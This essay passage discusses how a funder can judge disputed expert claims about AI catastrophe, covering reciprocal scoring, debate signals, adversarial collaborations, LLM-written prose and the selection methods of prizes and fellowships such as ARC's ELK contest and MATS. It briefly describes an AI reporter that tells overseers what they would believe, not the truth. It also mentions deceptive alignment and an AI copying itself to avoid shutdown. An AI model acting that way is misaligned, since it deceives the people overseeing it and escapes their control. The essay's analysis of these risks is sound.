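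But people can also agree on an answer without looking for the truth. In the paper's example, Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and they win a prize if all three give the same number. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. Once each expects the others to give one of these answers, none of them can gain by giving a different one. The careful answer is the only stable one if Bob and Charlie know that at least one forecaster will always do the careful modelling, and if they expect everyone who does it to reach the same number.

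Lazy agreement is a real risk. Lehmann describes an experiment with a related scheme in which people played repeatedly for rewards that depended on matching reports. They soon learned to coordinate on false reports that paid better, and were less truthful than people who received a flat fee. Cheating was easy in this game, and honesty only required people to report what they had seen, so the result may not apply to forecasters who rarely meet.

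To test reciprocal scoring, Karger and colleagues gave ten forecasting tasks to 1,284 people recruited online. Some earned rewards for predicting the real outcomes, some for predicting what a team of superforecasters would say, and some had no incentive to be accurate. The two incentive groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the group with no incentive. Those predicting the superforecasters' answers also spent as much time and consulted as many sources as those predicting the outcomes.

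Lehmann points out that this didn't test the full method. The participants were predicting a much more skilled group and probably assumed that the superforecasters would be close to the truth. The superforecasters were also scored on real outcomes. For AI catastrophe, the two teams would predict each other, and nobody's score would depend on what happened.

Karger and colleagues then used the full method during the Covid pandemic. Two teams of superforecasters estimated how 13 US government policies would affect the number of deaths. No one can observe these effects directly, because each policy was either adopted or not. The teams reached fairly similar estimates, and Karger and colleagues argue that the teams' recommendations look good in hindsight. But the teams could have agreed because they were right or because they thought alike.

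The paper also considers what happens when a forecaster knows something that the other team may not, such as an untranslated article. Taking it into account would move her forecast away from the other team's median, so she has a reason to ignore it. The paper suggests using large teams. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. This works for facts that are moderately hard to find, but if each person's chance is only 1%, all 50 will miss it 61% of the time. Even if someone does find it, the median may not move unless they convince their teammates.

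Lehmann explains the same problem with a game in which two players earn points for giving a picture the same label. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to write "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. In AI risk, the person who has noticed something new may be the one the officer is looking for, but rewarding agreement encourages her to keep quiet about it.

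*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends reciprocal scoring for forecasts of existential risk. The method solves the payment problem and could make careless forecasters work harder, but it relies on the other team having no strong shared bias. Its inventors suggest addressing this by recruiting people with good records, but such people can still share a bias.

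The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, for instance, gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning olympiad gold by July 2025. AI did win gold, so a researcher who believed the chance was 30% and said so would have got a better Brier score than they did (0.49 against 0.95, where lower is better). But if she had been paid for matching their forecast, her best answer would have been 2.3%.

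## Judging the reasoning itself

A researcher who has noticed something that her colleagues missed will do badly on most of the signals discussed so far, because few people agree with her yet and it is too early to check her forecasts. If her idea is good, the first evidence of that will be in her argument. The foundation officer can't determine whether the argument is right, but he may be able to tell whether she reasons like someone who knows the subject.

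### What a novice can learn from a debate

Goldman divides an expert's statements into esoteric ones, which only people in the field can judge, and exoteric ones, which anybody can check, now or later. For the officer, "training favours simple goals" is esoteric, while "my opponent wrote the opposite in 2023" is exoteric. Most of the premises in an expert's argument are esoteric, and a novice will also struggle to judge how well they support the conclusion. So his reason for accepting the conclusion can seldom be that he followed the argument.

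Goldman thinks the officer can sometimes learn something indirectly. Suppose the worried applicant has an answer to every piece of evidence the sceptic offers, and the sceptic never answers hers. Goldman calls this dialectical superiority. The officer can't tell whether any of the answers is correct, but one good explanation for the pattern is that the worried applicant knows more, and people who know more are more often right. Goldman trusts quick and smooth replies much less, because a well-coached witness can produce them too. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who warns that an expert's manner is an especially poor guide where people will pay a lot for experts with a convincing one, as they do in court.

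Debate performance is weaker evidence of sound views when more people can fake it. Suppose 60% of researchers with sound views could answer every objection, but only 10% of those with unsound views could. Answering every objection would then be six times as likely for a researcher with sound views, and would raise a 10% chance that someone's views are sound to 40%. If researchers with unsound views practised until half of them could do it, it would be only 1.2 times as likely, and the chance would rise only to about 12%.

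People have argued about AI catastrophe online for over twenty years. Someone who has spent ten of those years answering objections will have a reply to all the usual ones, unlike an engineer who first thought about the subject last weekend. The officer would learn from their debate which of them knows the arguments better, but the engineer might still be right.

### The case for giving up

Levy (2024) argues in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that philosophers should stop looking for ways to help novices choose between experts. He accepts that Goldman's five sources of evidence are the right ones and that people use them, but he thinks using them well in a serious dispute takes the expertise that novices lack. He expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts every time, unless the experts are also skilled debaters. A novice can't judge whether scientists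 rely too much on each other's opinions without knowing how much they should, which varies even between branches of one discipline. Track records help when anyone can interpret them, but such records usually settle the dispute, so most of the disputes that remain have unclear records.

Levy compares the novice to an epistemic trespasser, an expert who passes judgement on a question outside her own field. An expert on how viruses evolve, for example, usually has no special competence to say whether a lockdown was worth its costs. Philosophers generally treat such judgements as unreliable, and Levy argues that a novice who sides with one of two experts is doing the same thing with less training. He thinks people use the criteria to extend trust they already have. Two people who disagree may each believe the credentials issued by the institutions they trust. Both are following Goldman's advice,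 and it works for whoever trusted the right institutions to begin with.

Levy would rather promote better trust. That seems sensible for his main examples, climate change and Covid, because both have established sciences and some of the people attacking climate science are dishonest. On AI catastrophe, his advice has the same problem as Grundmann's advice to trust science, because the officer would first have to know whom to trust.

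Levy's argument also works better against judging who is the better expert than against answering smaller questions. The officer isn't trespassing if he looks up a quotation or notices that two of an applicant's probabilities contradict each other. These checks may show that she is careless, but they wouldn't show that her rival is right.

### When every argument convinces

An officer who reads both applicants' papers may find each one convincing until he reads the other. Scott Alexander, who wrote about the lazy security guard, once had this problem with ancient history. In his 2013 essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, he recalls that *Ages in Chaos*, by the pseudohistorian Immanuel Velikovsky, seemed obviously correct when he read it. Then he read the rebuttals and couldn't believe he had been so stupid, and then the replies to the rebuttals and felt silly for having doubted Velikovsky.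 This went on for several more rounds.

Alexander escaped by reading other cranks. Each had seemingly unanswerable evidence for the origin of the Noah's Flood story, but one traced it to the fall of Atlantis, another to a change in the Earth's orbit and another to a meteor. They couldn't all be right, so he concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones in this field. He now believes the archaeology professors and refuses to let anyone argue him out of it. If false arguments convince him as often as true ones, being convinced is no evidence that an argument is true (its likelihood ratio is 1), and he should keep the opinion he started with.

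The officer can repeat this experiment on purpose by reading the best short case for each of five mutually exclusive views about AI. Suppose four of them convince him. At least three of those four must be false, so he seems to find most false cases convincing. If one of the five views is true, at least 75% of the false cases convinced him. Even if true cases always convince him, they are then at most 1.33 times as likely to do so as false ones, so being convinced would raise a view from a 20% chance to at most 25%. Five essays are a small sample, but most people have never tested themselves at all.

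Alexander's solution was to trust the professors, which is harder when they disagree. He recommends it only for notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and trusts his own reasoning on most subjects. He is glad that some people still take strange arguments seriously. He thinks they are more likely to become terrorists or homeopaths, but also the only ones who can discover that something everyone believes is wrong. An officer who ignored every strange argument would not be fooled by Velikovsky, but would also never fund anyone who had discovered a new danger.

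### Checks an outsider can make

Clearer Thinking's *How can you tell who is a valid expert* lists twelve signs of a trustworthy expert, including saying how confident she is, admitting ignorance, saying where she departs from the consensus, and sending people to other sources. Clearer Thinking, which makes tools for improving judgement, gives no data on how well these signs work, and some are easy to imitate, such as saying "my best guess is". But the list includes the useful principle that strong evidence is easier to find for a true claim than for a false one, while an emotional appeal is equally easy for both. The officer should therefore look for things an applicant would find harder to do if she were wrong.

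He could start by picking five factual claims at random from each applicant's main paper and tracing them to their sources. If he instead picks the claims that sound wrong to him, he will mostly test the ones he already dislikes. Suppose a paper makes 40 checkable claims and eight are false. Five random checks have a 69% chance of finding at least one of the eight. If only two are false, the chance is 24%. Checking sources catches careless work and misquotation, and could have caught the mismatch between the abstract and the detailed results in Field's survey. It doesn't catch wrong conclusions drawn from correct facts, and some arguments about catastrophe contain hardly any facts to check.

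He has already asked both applicants which events would change their estimates. He can also ask how their estimates would change if their premises were false. If the worried applicant says that her case depends on AI systems developing goals of their own, he can ask what her estimate would be if they didn't. An answer of "about the same" would suggest that she gave him the argument she thought would persuade him and believes the conclusion for some other reason. He can also ask when she last changed her mind about something important. According to Clearer Thinking, an expert who has never done so probably hasn't found her mistakes, though a long history of mistakes would count against her too.

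Another check, which takes an afternoon, is to have each applicant write half a page on why the other believes what she does, and have the other mark what is wrong or missing. This catches people who have only ever rejected a caricature of the opposing view. Suppose 90% of people with sound views can write a summary that their opponent accepts, and 60% of the others can. People with sound views are then only 1.5 times as likely to pass, so passing raises a 10% chance of sound views to 14%. They are a quarter as likely to fail, so failing lowers it to under 3%. These figures are invented, but failure is more informative than success whenever most people can pass.

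Dahlgren suggests comparing an author's essay with an interview, arguing that it is harder to lie in speech than in writing. The author has full control over an essay, whereas a good interviewer can expose flaws in her reasoning. Dahlgren treats it as a warning sign if an argument is much less convincing in the interview, but grants that not everyone is as persuasive aloud. The author may be shy or speaking her third language. The officer should therefore ignore fluency and look for differences in what she claims. For example, the essay might give a 50% chance that we all die, while she tells a sympathetic podcaster that it is certain or admits to a hostile one that she has no idea.

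### Should extreme views count against someone?

Dahlgren also tells readers to beware of any kind of extreme, and to check quickly whether the author is known for radical opinions or belongs to an organisation with an unusual agenda. On this view, radical ideas deserve a hearing but carry a greater burden of proof. The obvious objection is that some radical views are true, and this rule penalises the people who hold them.

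A heavier burden of proof for radical claims is easy to defend. Suppose half of the ordinary claims in some field are true, but only 5% of the radical ones are. An argument with a likelihood ratio of 9 raises an ordinary claim to 90% and a radical one to 32%. The radical claim would need a ratio of 171 to reach 90%. The reader has given both arguments the same weight, so this isn't prejudice. A 32% probability is still high if the claim is that a new technology might kill everyone, so a reader can think a radical claim is probably false and still fund research into it.

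Checking the author's background is more doubtful. If a reader starts the claim at 5% because it is radical, and later divides the odds by three because its author is known for radical claims, he may be penalising it twice, since she may be known as a radical only because of this claim. A history of unrelated wild claims would be new information.

It is also unclear what counts as extreme on AI risk. Many economists find an estimate of one in two extreme, while some of Yudkowsky's colleagues find it moderate. The sceptic's estimate of one in a thousand requires great confidence about a technology that doesn't exist yet, even though it sounds moderate. If the officer applied Dahlgren's rule only to the applicant who sounded stranger to him, his choice of whom to scrutinise would depend on what his own friends believe.

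A law student who commented on Alexander's essay gave an example of a lone dissenter who now looks right. When the US Supreme Court upheld compulsory sterilisation in *Buck v. Bell* (1927), only Pierce Butler dissented, and the student considered him wrong about everything else. Famous and brilliant colleagues voted with the majority, and the arguments for sterilisation were apparently very convincing. Someone wary of extremes would have sided with the majority. But it's hard to see how someone who assessed the reasoning carefully would have done better, because Butler gave no reasons for his dissent.

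Dahlgren is most troubled by authors who promote radical opinions and refuse to discuss them with the public. This complaint seems fair whether or not the opinions are true, because these authors have removed most of the ways to check them.

### Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky

A public exchange shows what these checks can do. In June 2022, Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone. Paul Christiano answered with dozens of numbered points in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, and Yudkowsky and several other specialists replied in the comments.

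Christiano begins with substantial points of agreement. He thinks powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly taking power from humanity. He also thinks such systems could plausibly exist soon, probably without a strong consensus that they are dangerous, and that the world might respond uselessly even if there were one. A reader who knew only that the two men disagreed might have wrongly assumed that Christiano dismissed the danger.

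Christiano's summary of Yudkowsky's views was not always accurate. He described Yudkowsky as fairly confident that nobody can train a powerful system by having it imitate human thoughts, because too much thinking happens below the surface. One reader had understood Yudkowsky to mean only that imitation wouldn't make a system safe, and Yudkowsky confirmed this. He said such training can certainly produce a powerful system, but that in the limit the system would be a planner in its own right that had worked out how to imitate people. Christiano's misreading is understandable, because Yudkowsky's original list had called such training hard and probably impossible, except for systems that contained an intelligence of their own. Another specialist, who agreed with almost all of the reply, thought Christiano had misread a different point.

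Christiano did better at changing his mind. He had claimed that AI could make human alignment researchers obsolete while it was still worse than people in many ways. When the same specialist doubted this, Christiano said his claim was incorrect and explained what he now thought.

He also named evidence bearing on the dispute about imitation. He thought the language models of the time could plan mainly because they imitated people who plan. If more powerful models continued to work that way, he would take each one as weak evidence that the change Yudkowsky feared would come later. He invited Yudkowsky to make his own predictions. But he also said that 50% seemed a more reasonable place to start and that it was up to Yudkowsky to argue for something else, which is a way of winning a point without giving evidence. He apologised for this, since he knew Yudkowsky hated the move.

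The summary of AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Paul Christiano* describes many of his disagreements with Yudkowsky's institute as messy and not yet precise. The numbered points in his essay make the disagreement look tidier. He may have sharpened his views in the three years between the interview and the essay, but numbering the points doesn't make them precise.

Many readers liked Christiano's reply, and one said they found themselves nodding along. Another reader's agreement is better evidence, because he had privately written his own list of objections before he saw Christiano's, and the two lists overlapped a lot. Yudkowsky asked him why he had kept his list private, and wondered whether people were waiting for Christiano to disagree first.

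The officer could reasonably conclude from this that Christiano corrects his mistakes and that Yudkowsky is more certain than his published arguments justify, a conclusion that also fits Yudkowsky's record of predictions. The officer couldn't conclude that any particular probability is right. Christiano's care makes his reasoning easier to check, but he could still be starting from a mistaken premise.

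### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued in their spare time, without a referee. The Forecasting Research Institute organised a more deliberate attempt, asking 22 people to find predictions that would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, calls it an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their views.

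The project ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The eleven sceptics came from the institute's 2022 tournament, where they had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1% and given good reasons. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The eleven worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side and had to summarise that person's views. They also argued on a private forum, where moderators stepped in if the tone became hostile. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

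| Median forecast | Sceptics | Worried participants |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (at the start) | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same (at the end) | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI has severe negative effects within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
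| Year by which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The two sides hardly converged, and some of the changes in their estimates had nothing to do with the discussions. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. The sceptics' median rose slightly, but their average fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

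Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. At the end, each side listed the best arguments for both positions, and the lists largely matched. The sceptics could explain why many different goals might lead an AI to seek power, and the worried participants could explain why it would be hard to kill every last person. Field blamed much scepticism on ignorance of the arguments, but that probably doesn't explain these sceptics' views. Rosenberg and colleagues admit there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer to reach.

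The two sides' main disagreement wasn't about the next few years, either. One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar group would discover before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between their forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

Part of the reason is that a consistent person's possible future estimates must average out to her present one. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% can't expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising it to 1%. So the officer's sceptical applicant may simply be consistent when she says that nothing likely to happen soon would change her mind much.

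The deeper disagreements were about how soon AI will far surpass people, how often it will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it is to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. These disagreements rested on different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The worried participants started from what happened to other large mammals after humans arrived, and were more willing to rely on theory. The officer can ask his applicants about these assumptions. Even if the officer has no opinion about neural networks, he may have one about whether long theoretical arguments usually predict well.

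One finding is a reason to be cautious about both sides. For each group, one of the most informative questions was whether its own peers would change their estimates by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think the likelier explanation is that participants expected their peers to move only in response to important new evidence, but participants may also just have been following their peers.

The sample was small, and the institute had chosen people partly because they were easy to work with, so bitter opponents might have changed their views even less. But other adversarial collaborations have had similar results. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of the scholars who took part in one described some change of belief, on their own side or their opponent's. Another 24% reported no change, and about 41% gave a more complicated answer, such as having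 learned when each side's theory holds.

### When good prose became cheap

Until a few years ago, a clear and well-organised proposal was some evidence of ability, because writing one took days and was hard without understanding the subject, but a language model can now produce one in a minute.

In *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert studied how language models affected job applications, using data from the website Freelancer.com. Employers were willing to pay considerably more for workers whose applications were tailored to the job before language models arrived, but not afterwards. Using a simulation of the market, Galdin and Silbert estimated that if written applications revealed nothing about ability, employers would hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The mechanism would be the same for grant proposals.

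*Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models* (Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues, 2025) reports something similar for research papers. More complex writing tended to go with better work in papers written without a language model's help, but with worse work in papers written with it. An officer who still takes sophisticated prose as a good sign could therefore do worse than one who ignores it.

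Being able to recognise machine-written text may not protect him. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, people who debated the model correctly identified it about three times in four, but those who believed they had faced a machine moved further towards its position than those who believed they had faced a person. This is only a correlation, and perhaps being persuaded led people to guess that their opponent was a machine. GPT-4 is also an old model, so its successors may be harder to recognise.

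A newcomer with a chatbot can now produce a long theory of consciousness or alignment that sounds expert even to its author, so forums that depend on written arguments have had to respond. In March 2025 LessWrong's moderators published a policy asking people who used AI to spend at least a minute on every 50 words, to leave out anything they hadn't verified or didn't understand, and to avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. A 2,000-word post would need at least 40 minutes, which is still far less than it would take to write by hand. The policy can discourage people from pasting in whatever the chatbot produced, but readers can't see how long anyone spent or what they understood.

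The officer can see more of this in conversation. If he asks an applicant to explain without notes the weakest step of her proposal, he will at least find out whether she knows what it is. He can learn more from a short trial task.

### What to do with an outsider's argument

It has long been hard to decide how much attention to give someone from outside the field who claims to have found something fundamental, and it is harder now that prose takes little effort to produce. In early 2024, a fundraising appeal for AI Safety Camp, a programme in which teams of volunteers try out safety research part-time, led to a dispute about Forrest Landry. Landry argues that nobody could ever control an advanced AI well enough to keep it safe. If he is right, most alignment research is futile and the money should go towards stopping such systems from being built.

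One critic of the camp put the chance that Landry's work was crankery at over 90%. He admitted that he didn't understand a defence of it, and said he wouldn't read the original because it was hard to read and probably wrong. He was relying partly on prestige, he said, because his own judgement might be biased. Christiano had earlier written that the whole scientific community would probably consider Landry's writing crankery.

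A defender asked about the other 5% or 10%. He pointed out that new ideas, such as Gödel's incompleteness theorem, have often looked strange to insiders. He said the philosopher Anders Sandberg had spent six hours discussing the argument. He also worried that quick, confident judgements by insiders would turn the field into an echo chamber.

Both men had a point. The critic's haste led to at least one probable error about something easy to check. He judged the camp's research partly by a post that he thought had taken 24 weeks of full-time work. A member of the team replied that it had taken more like 12 to 15 weeks, and that they had been beginners working about ten hours a week. But the defender's argument would justify reading almost anything, since anyone can claim that their work has a 5% chance of overturning the field and so deserves a full review. Gödel is also a poor example, because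 he had a doctorate in the subject and John von Neumann saw the importance of his result almost at once.

Reviewing such arguments in two stages would take far less time than reviewing them all in full, and would lose fewer sound ones than dismissing them all. Suppose a field receives 200 a year, two of them sound, and a full review takes a specialist 40 hours. Reviewing them all would take 8,000 hours, or more than four people working full-time. Now suppose a specialist first spends two hours on each, which is enough to pass nine in ten of the sound arguments and one in ten of the others. About 22 would go on to a full review, and the whole process would take about 1,260 hours and lose, on average, one sound argument in ten.

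These figures are invented, and the weak point is the two-hour check. A specialist may reject a sound argument because it is badly written or uses unfamiliar terms, which is how Landry's supporters would explain his reception. The field can reduce this risk by asking the outsider for one page that states, in terms a specialist already uses, the step that the rest of the argument depends on. If the outsider can't write that page, the specialist has a fair reason to stop, even though the argument might still be right.

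## Prizes, fellowships and trial work as ways to find people

The officer is choosing between two applicants who already have a reputation. Next year his foundation could search more widely by announcing a prize, running a fellowship or paying strangers for a few weeks of trial work. It might then find a good thinker years before journalists and conference committees do. But most of the candidates will be unsuitable, and even a decent test will let some of them through.

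### The arithmetic of screening

Suppose 1,000 people apply and 50 of them have sound views. The judges pass 80% of those 50 and 20% of everyone else. A second, equally accurate panel then screens the people who passed, and a third screens whoever is left.

| | People left | Of whom sound | Share sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| After one round | 230 | 40 | 17% |
| After two rounds | 70 | 32 | 46% |
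| After three rounds | 33 | 26 | 77% |

Two rounds raise the share of applicants with sound views ninefold, which is impressive for such a crude test. But the foundation also rejects 18 of the 50 sound applicants, more than a third. Any one rejected applicant still has only about a 2% chance of having sound views, so an outsider would be right to assume that she probably doesn't.

The table assumes that the panels make their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that 95 of the unsound applicants hold a theory that every panel likes, so they always pass, while the other unsound applicants pass each round 11% of the time. A single panel would still pass 20% of unsound applicants, so a foundation that checked each panel separately would see nothing wrong. But 106 unsound applicants would survive two rounds instead of 38, and sound applicants would make up 23% of the survivors instead of 46%.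 If two panels agreed about everybody, the second would change nothing, and a sound applicant whose way of arguing the first panel found strange would get no second chance.

### A prize for solving a problem

A prize can attract people whom an employer would never interview, because the judges only have to read their entries. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), founded by Paul Christiano, offered prizes for ideas on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI to report what it knows. ARC's example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. People train a "reporter" to answer questions about the vault, but they can correct it only when they know the answer themselves. The reporter might therefore learn to say whatever a person watching the cameras would believe, even if the AI knows that a thief has put a screen in front of the cameras. Entrants proposed ways to train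 an honest reporter, and ARC looked for a case in which each proposal would fail.

Sam Marks won a prize for proposing to penalise a reporter whose answers jump when the world has barely changed. In a series of robberies, each thief might put up the screen faster than the last. Once a thief does it between two camera frames, a reporter that copies human beliefs switches from saying the diamond is gone to saying it is safe, although that robbery was almost identical to the one before. An honest reporter would give the same answer both times. ARC's counterexample was that the AI might store its knowledge in a form where a tiny change matters a lot, as adding "not" to a sentence does, so the honest reporter's answers would jump too.

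The Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered $5,000 for a proposal that forced it to find a new counterexample and $50,000 for a new idea (*Prizes for ELK proposals*). It received 197 proposals. Nobody won $50,000, but ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 (*ELK prize results*, 2022). ARC said that several entries contained perspectives or tricks it hadn't seen, but that most explored approaches it had already considered.

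Some winners were already well known, including Holden Karnofsky, one of the people forum users most often followed on timelines. Another appears on the list only as "P". One person who received an award commented on *Prizes for ELK proposals* that they had been on LessWrong for about a month and now wanted to try harder at the problem. At least two winners, Marks and the astrophysicist Adam Jermyn, later became researchers at Anthropic. These cases are encouraging, but they are also the easiest to remember. To learn how well ARC chose, someone would also have to follow up the entrants who won nothing.

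The Alignment Research Center (ARC) warned that not winning wasn't a consistent signal of a proposal's value. It had made many fuzzy judgement calls, its standards had shifted slightly between the two halves of the contest, and it didn't have time to correct its mistakes. According to ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, eight of the first 25 entrants, about a third, won money. Over the whole contest, only about a sixth of proposals won a full prize. Later entrants may have faced stricter judges or may have repeated ideas that ARC had already answered.

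The contest tested whether people could invent ideas for a problem that ARC had defined. Someone who thought it was the wrong problem had no way to win. ARC also didn't ask anyone how likely a catastrophe was, so the officer could use the list of winners to find inventive researchers but not accurate estimates of that probability.

Prizes can also lose entrants. An earlier contest, the AI Alignment Prize, attracted 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries in its four rounds between 2017 and 2019, according to LessWrong. Entries fell even though each one's chance of an award rose from 15% to 40%. The organisers blamed the prize's lack of prestige and the time it took to run.

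### Paying people to disagree with the funder

In 2023, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) ran a contest for essays that might change its views on when transformative AI would arrive or how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reports 135 entries and six winners, who shared $225,000. All six essays challenged the funder's views. One argued that financial markets were not pricing in transformative AI within 30 years. Another put the chance of deceptive alignment, in which an AI only pretends to share its makers' goals, below 1% by default.

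Schukraft says the judges sometimes liked an entry because it argued crisply for a conclusion they rejected, so they did not simply reward people who agreed with them. He also says he can easily imagine another panel reasonably choosing different winners. Most of the essays concern events that may be decades away, so nobody can yet check whether the judges picked the right ones.

The contest wasn't a particularly good way of finding unknown people. Quintin Pope, who shared first prize, was already a prominent writer on LessWrong. Open Philanthropy separately gave $75,000, more than any of the contest prizes, to the Forecasting Research Institute for its tournament on existential risk, and called the results the best recent challenge to its worldview. But Open Philanthropy already knew the institute, having recommended grants of $6.3 million for its future research.

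Working for a chance at a prize also suits some people better than others. The average entry earned about $1,670, so someone who spent two full weeks on an essay could expect about $21 an hour on average, though they would probably win nothing and might win $50,000. A student might find that attractive, but an experienced economist with a full-time job would need some other reason to enter.

### A chain of trust

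A fellowship pays people to do research for some months under a more experienced mentor. MATS, the training programme whose recruits Wentworth criticised, now receives far more applications than it can accept, from both mentors and fellows. To choose mentors for the winter of 2024–25, MATS says its staff listed about 100 possible advisers, invited 30 and recruited 12, who worked at safety organisations, AI companies, policy institutes and grantmakers. The advisers rated 87 would-be mentors from 1 to 10, and a typical applicant received four ratings. MATS generally accepted anyone who averaged at least 7, and added some people with averages between 5 and 7 to keep the research varied. The mentors then chose the fellows.

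MATS calls this a "chain of trust", and it makes sense for staff who can't judge every kind of research themselves. But a mistake early in the chain affects everyone chosen later. If the staff choose 12 advisers who all overrate the same research, those advisers will choose mentors who do it, and the mentors will look for fellows who want to do more of it. Fame can also influence who is chosen. MATS accepted one mentor later than it had planned to finish choosing mentors, because that person was very prominent in the field.

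Fellowship applicants go through more stages. For the summer of 2026, about 2,200 people applied and about 120 received offers. A language model screened the applications and scored the materials of those who passed, and mentors reviewed roughly the top 600. Previously, each mentor's team had reviewed its own applicants. Central scoring takes less work and treats everyone alike, but it also applies the same biases to every applicant, whereas mentors with different biases might have rejected different people.

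MATS's scoring could easily exclude outsiders. In its call for autumn 2026, MATS says it looks for talent that traditional pipelines might overlook and welcomes technical researchers who have never worked in machine learning. But for the largest research track in the summer round, MATS multiplied an applicant's research score by 0.6 if their experience was in a distant field. An outsider with a perfect 10 would have received a 6, ranking below an insider with a 7.

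### Checking the judges' choices

MATS has done more than most programmes to find out whether its selection works. An unsigned analysis of its data, MATS (2026), compares what applicants submitted with the ratings mentors gave them during the programme. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports that in one cohort, a randomly chosen successful applicant had outscored a randomly chosen unsuccessful one on a timed coding test about 77% of the time. But among those admitted, test scores had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings. The same thing happened in two other cohorts, and the analysis recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight.

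This doesn't quite show that coding skill is useless. Mentors could rate only the people MATS had admitted, and someone who got in with a poor coding score had probably impressed the judges in another way. Coding skill and other strengths would then be negatively correlated among fellows, just as quality and extremity were among famous researchers. To find out whether coding skill matters, MATS would have to admit a few randomly chosen applicants with low scores and not tell their mentors.

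The whole application was a somewhat better predictor than the coding test. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports that the available features explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in three successive cohorts. These figures overstate the application's predictive power, because each cohort had only 55 to 67 fellows with complete data. In a group of 57, five irrelevant measures would explain about 9% of the variation by chance. The analysis concludes that an application can identify people who are unlikely to succeed, but that ranking the top fifth of applicants precisely is mostly guesswork.

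Mentors' ratings are also a questionable measure of success. The mentors had chosen these fellows, and their ratings of research skill, subject knowledge and commitment to the mission tended to rise and fall together, so they may reflect each mentor's general impression of a fellow. None of the ratings measures whether a fellow's views on AI catastrophe are sound.

Senior researchers' first impressions seem to be fairly noisy. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) cites one senior researcher's retrospective assessment of 60 junior ones. On average, the later ratings were almost the same as the initial ones, but individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. The two people who eventually did best had first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". If the changes were independent and followed a bell curve, someone who started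 one point behind another person would have a 30% chance of ending up ahead, and someone who started three points behind would have a 6% chance. First impressions could therefore separate strong candidates from weak ones, but not candidates just above the admission cutoff from those just below it.

Lawrence Chan writes in *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* that OpenAI twice rejected him for an internship without an interview, and that reviewers harshly criticized the first draft of his first paper. He later became one of the 12 advisers who chose mentors for MATS. He has also met people who gave up on AI safety after a rejection, and many more who were afraid to apply for anything after one bad conversation with a top researcher. If others react the same way, some of the 18 sound people the two panels turned away won't apply again.

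### What happened to the people they rejected

Programmes usually defend their choices by pointing to what their alumni did next. MATS says 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI safety. But a programme that admits people who were already likely to succeed in the field will have successful alumni even if it teaches them nothing. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety, checked 17 training programmes and found that none had published a comparison with the applicants it rejected. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims.

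She proposes comparing applicants who only just got in with those who only just missed out. The two groups should be nearly alike, so a large gap between their later careers would probably be due to the programme. The study could be cheap because application scores already exist and many careers are visible online. MATS's director, Ryan Kidd, replied in the comments that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into the field faster, and that its most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. Another reader objected that a programme may exist mainly for its three best participants, who are far above the cutoff. Thomas-Walters answered that those three are also the people most likely to have succeeded without it.

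Her study would measure how much a programme helps people, but the officer wants to know whether the judges can recognise sound thinkers. To find out, he would need to know how the rejected applicants' ideas turned out, including those of people who carried on without support. A programme could record its judges' scores and reasons now, and in five years ask someone who hasn't seen them to assess the applicants' work.

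A rejection may also have nothing to do with quality. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) says that Scott Alexander's grants programme funded 42 of 654 applications and turned down many good ideas because it couldn't evaluate them in enough depth, had a conflict of interest or didn't have the money. Failing to get one of these grants should hardly count against an applicant.

### Watching people work

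A trial task lets judges see something closer to the work itself. MATS tested about 400 applicants for its summer 2026 programme on research taste, the ability to tell which research is worth doing. The labels it gave them ranged from "Exceeds expectations" to "Cheated", which was for applicants it flagged for misusing AI.

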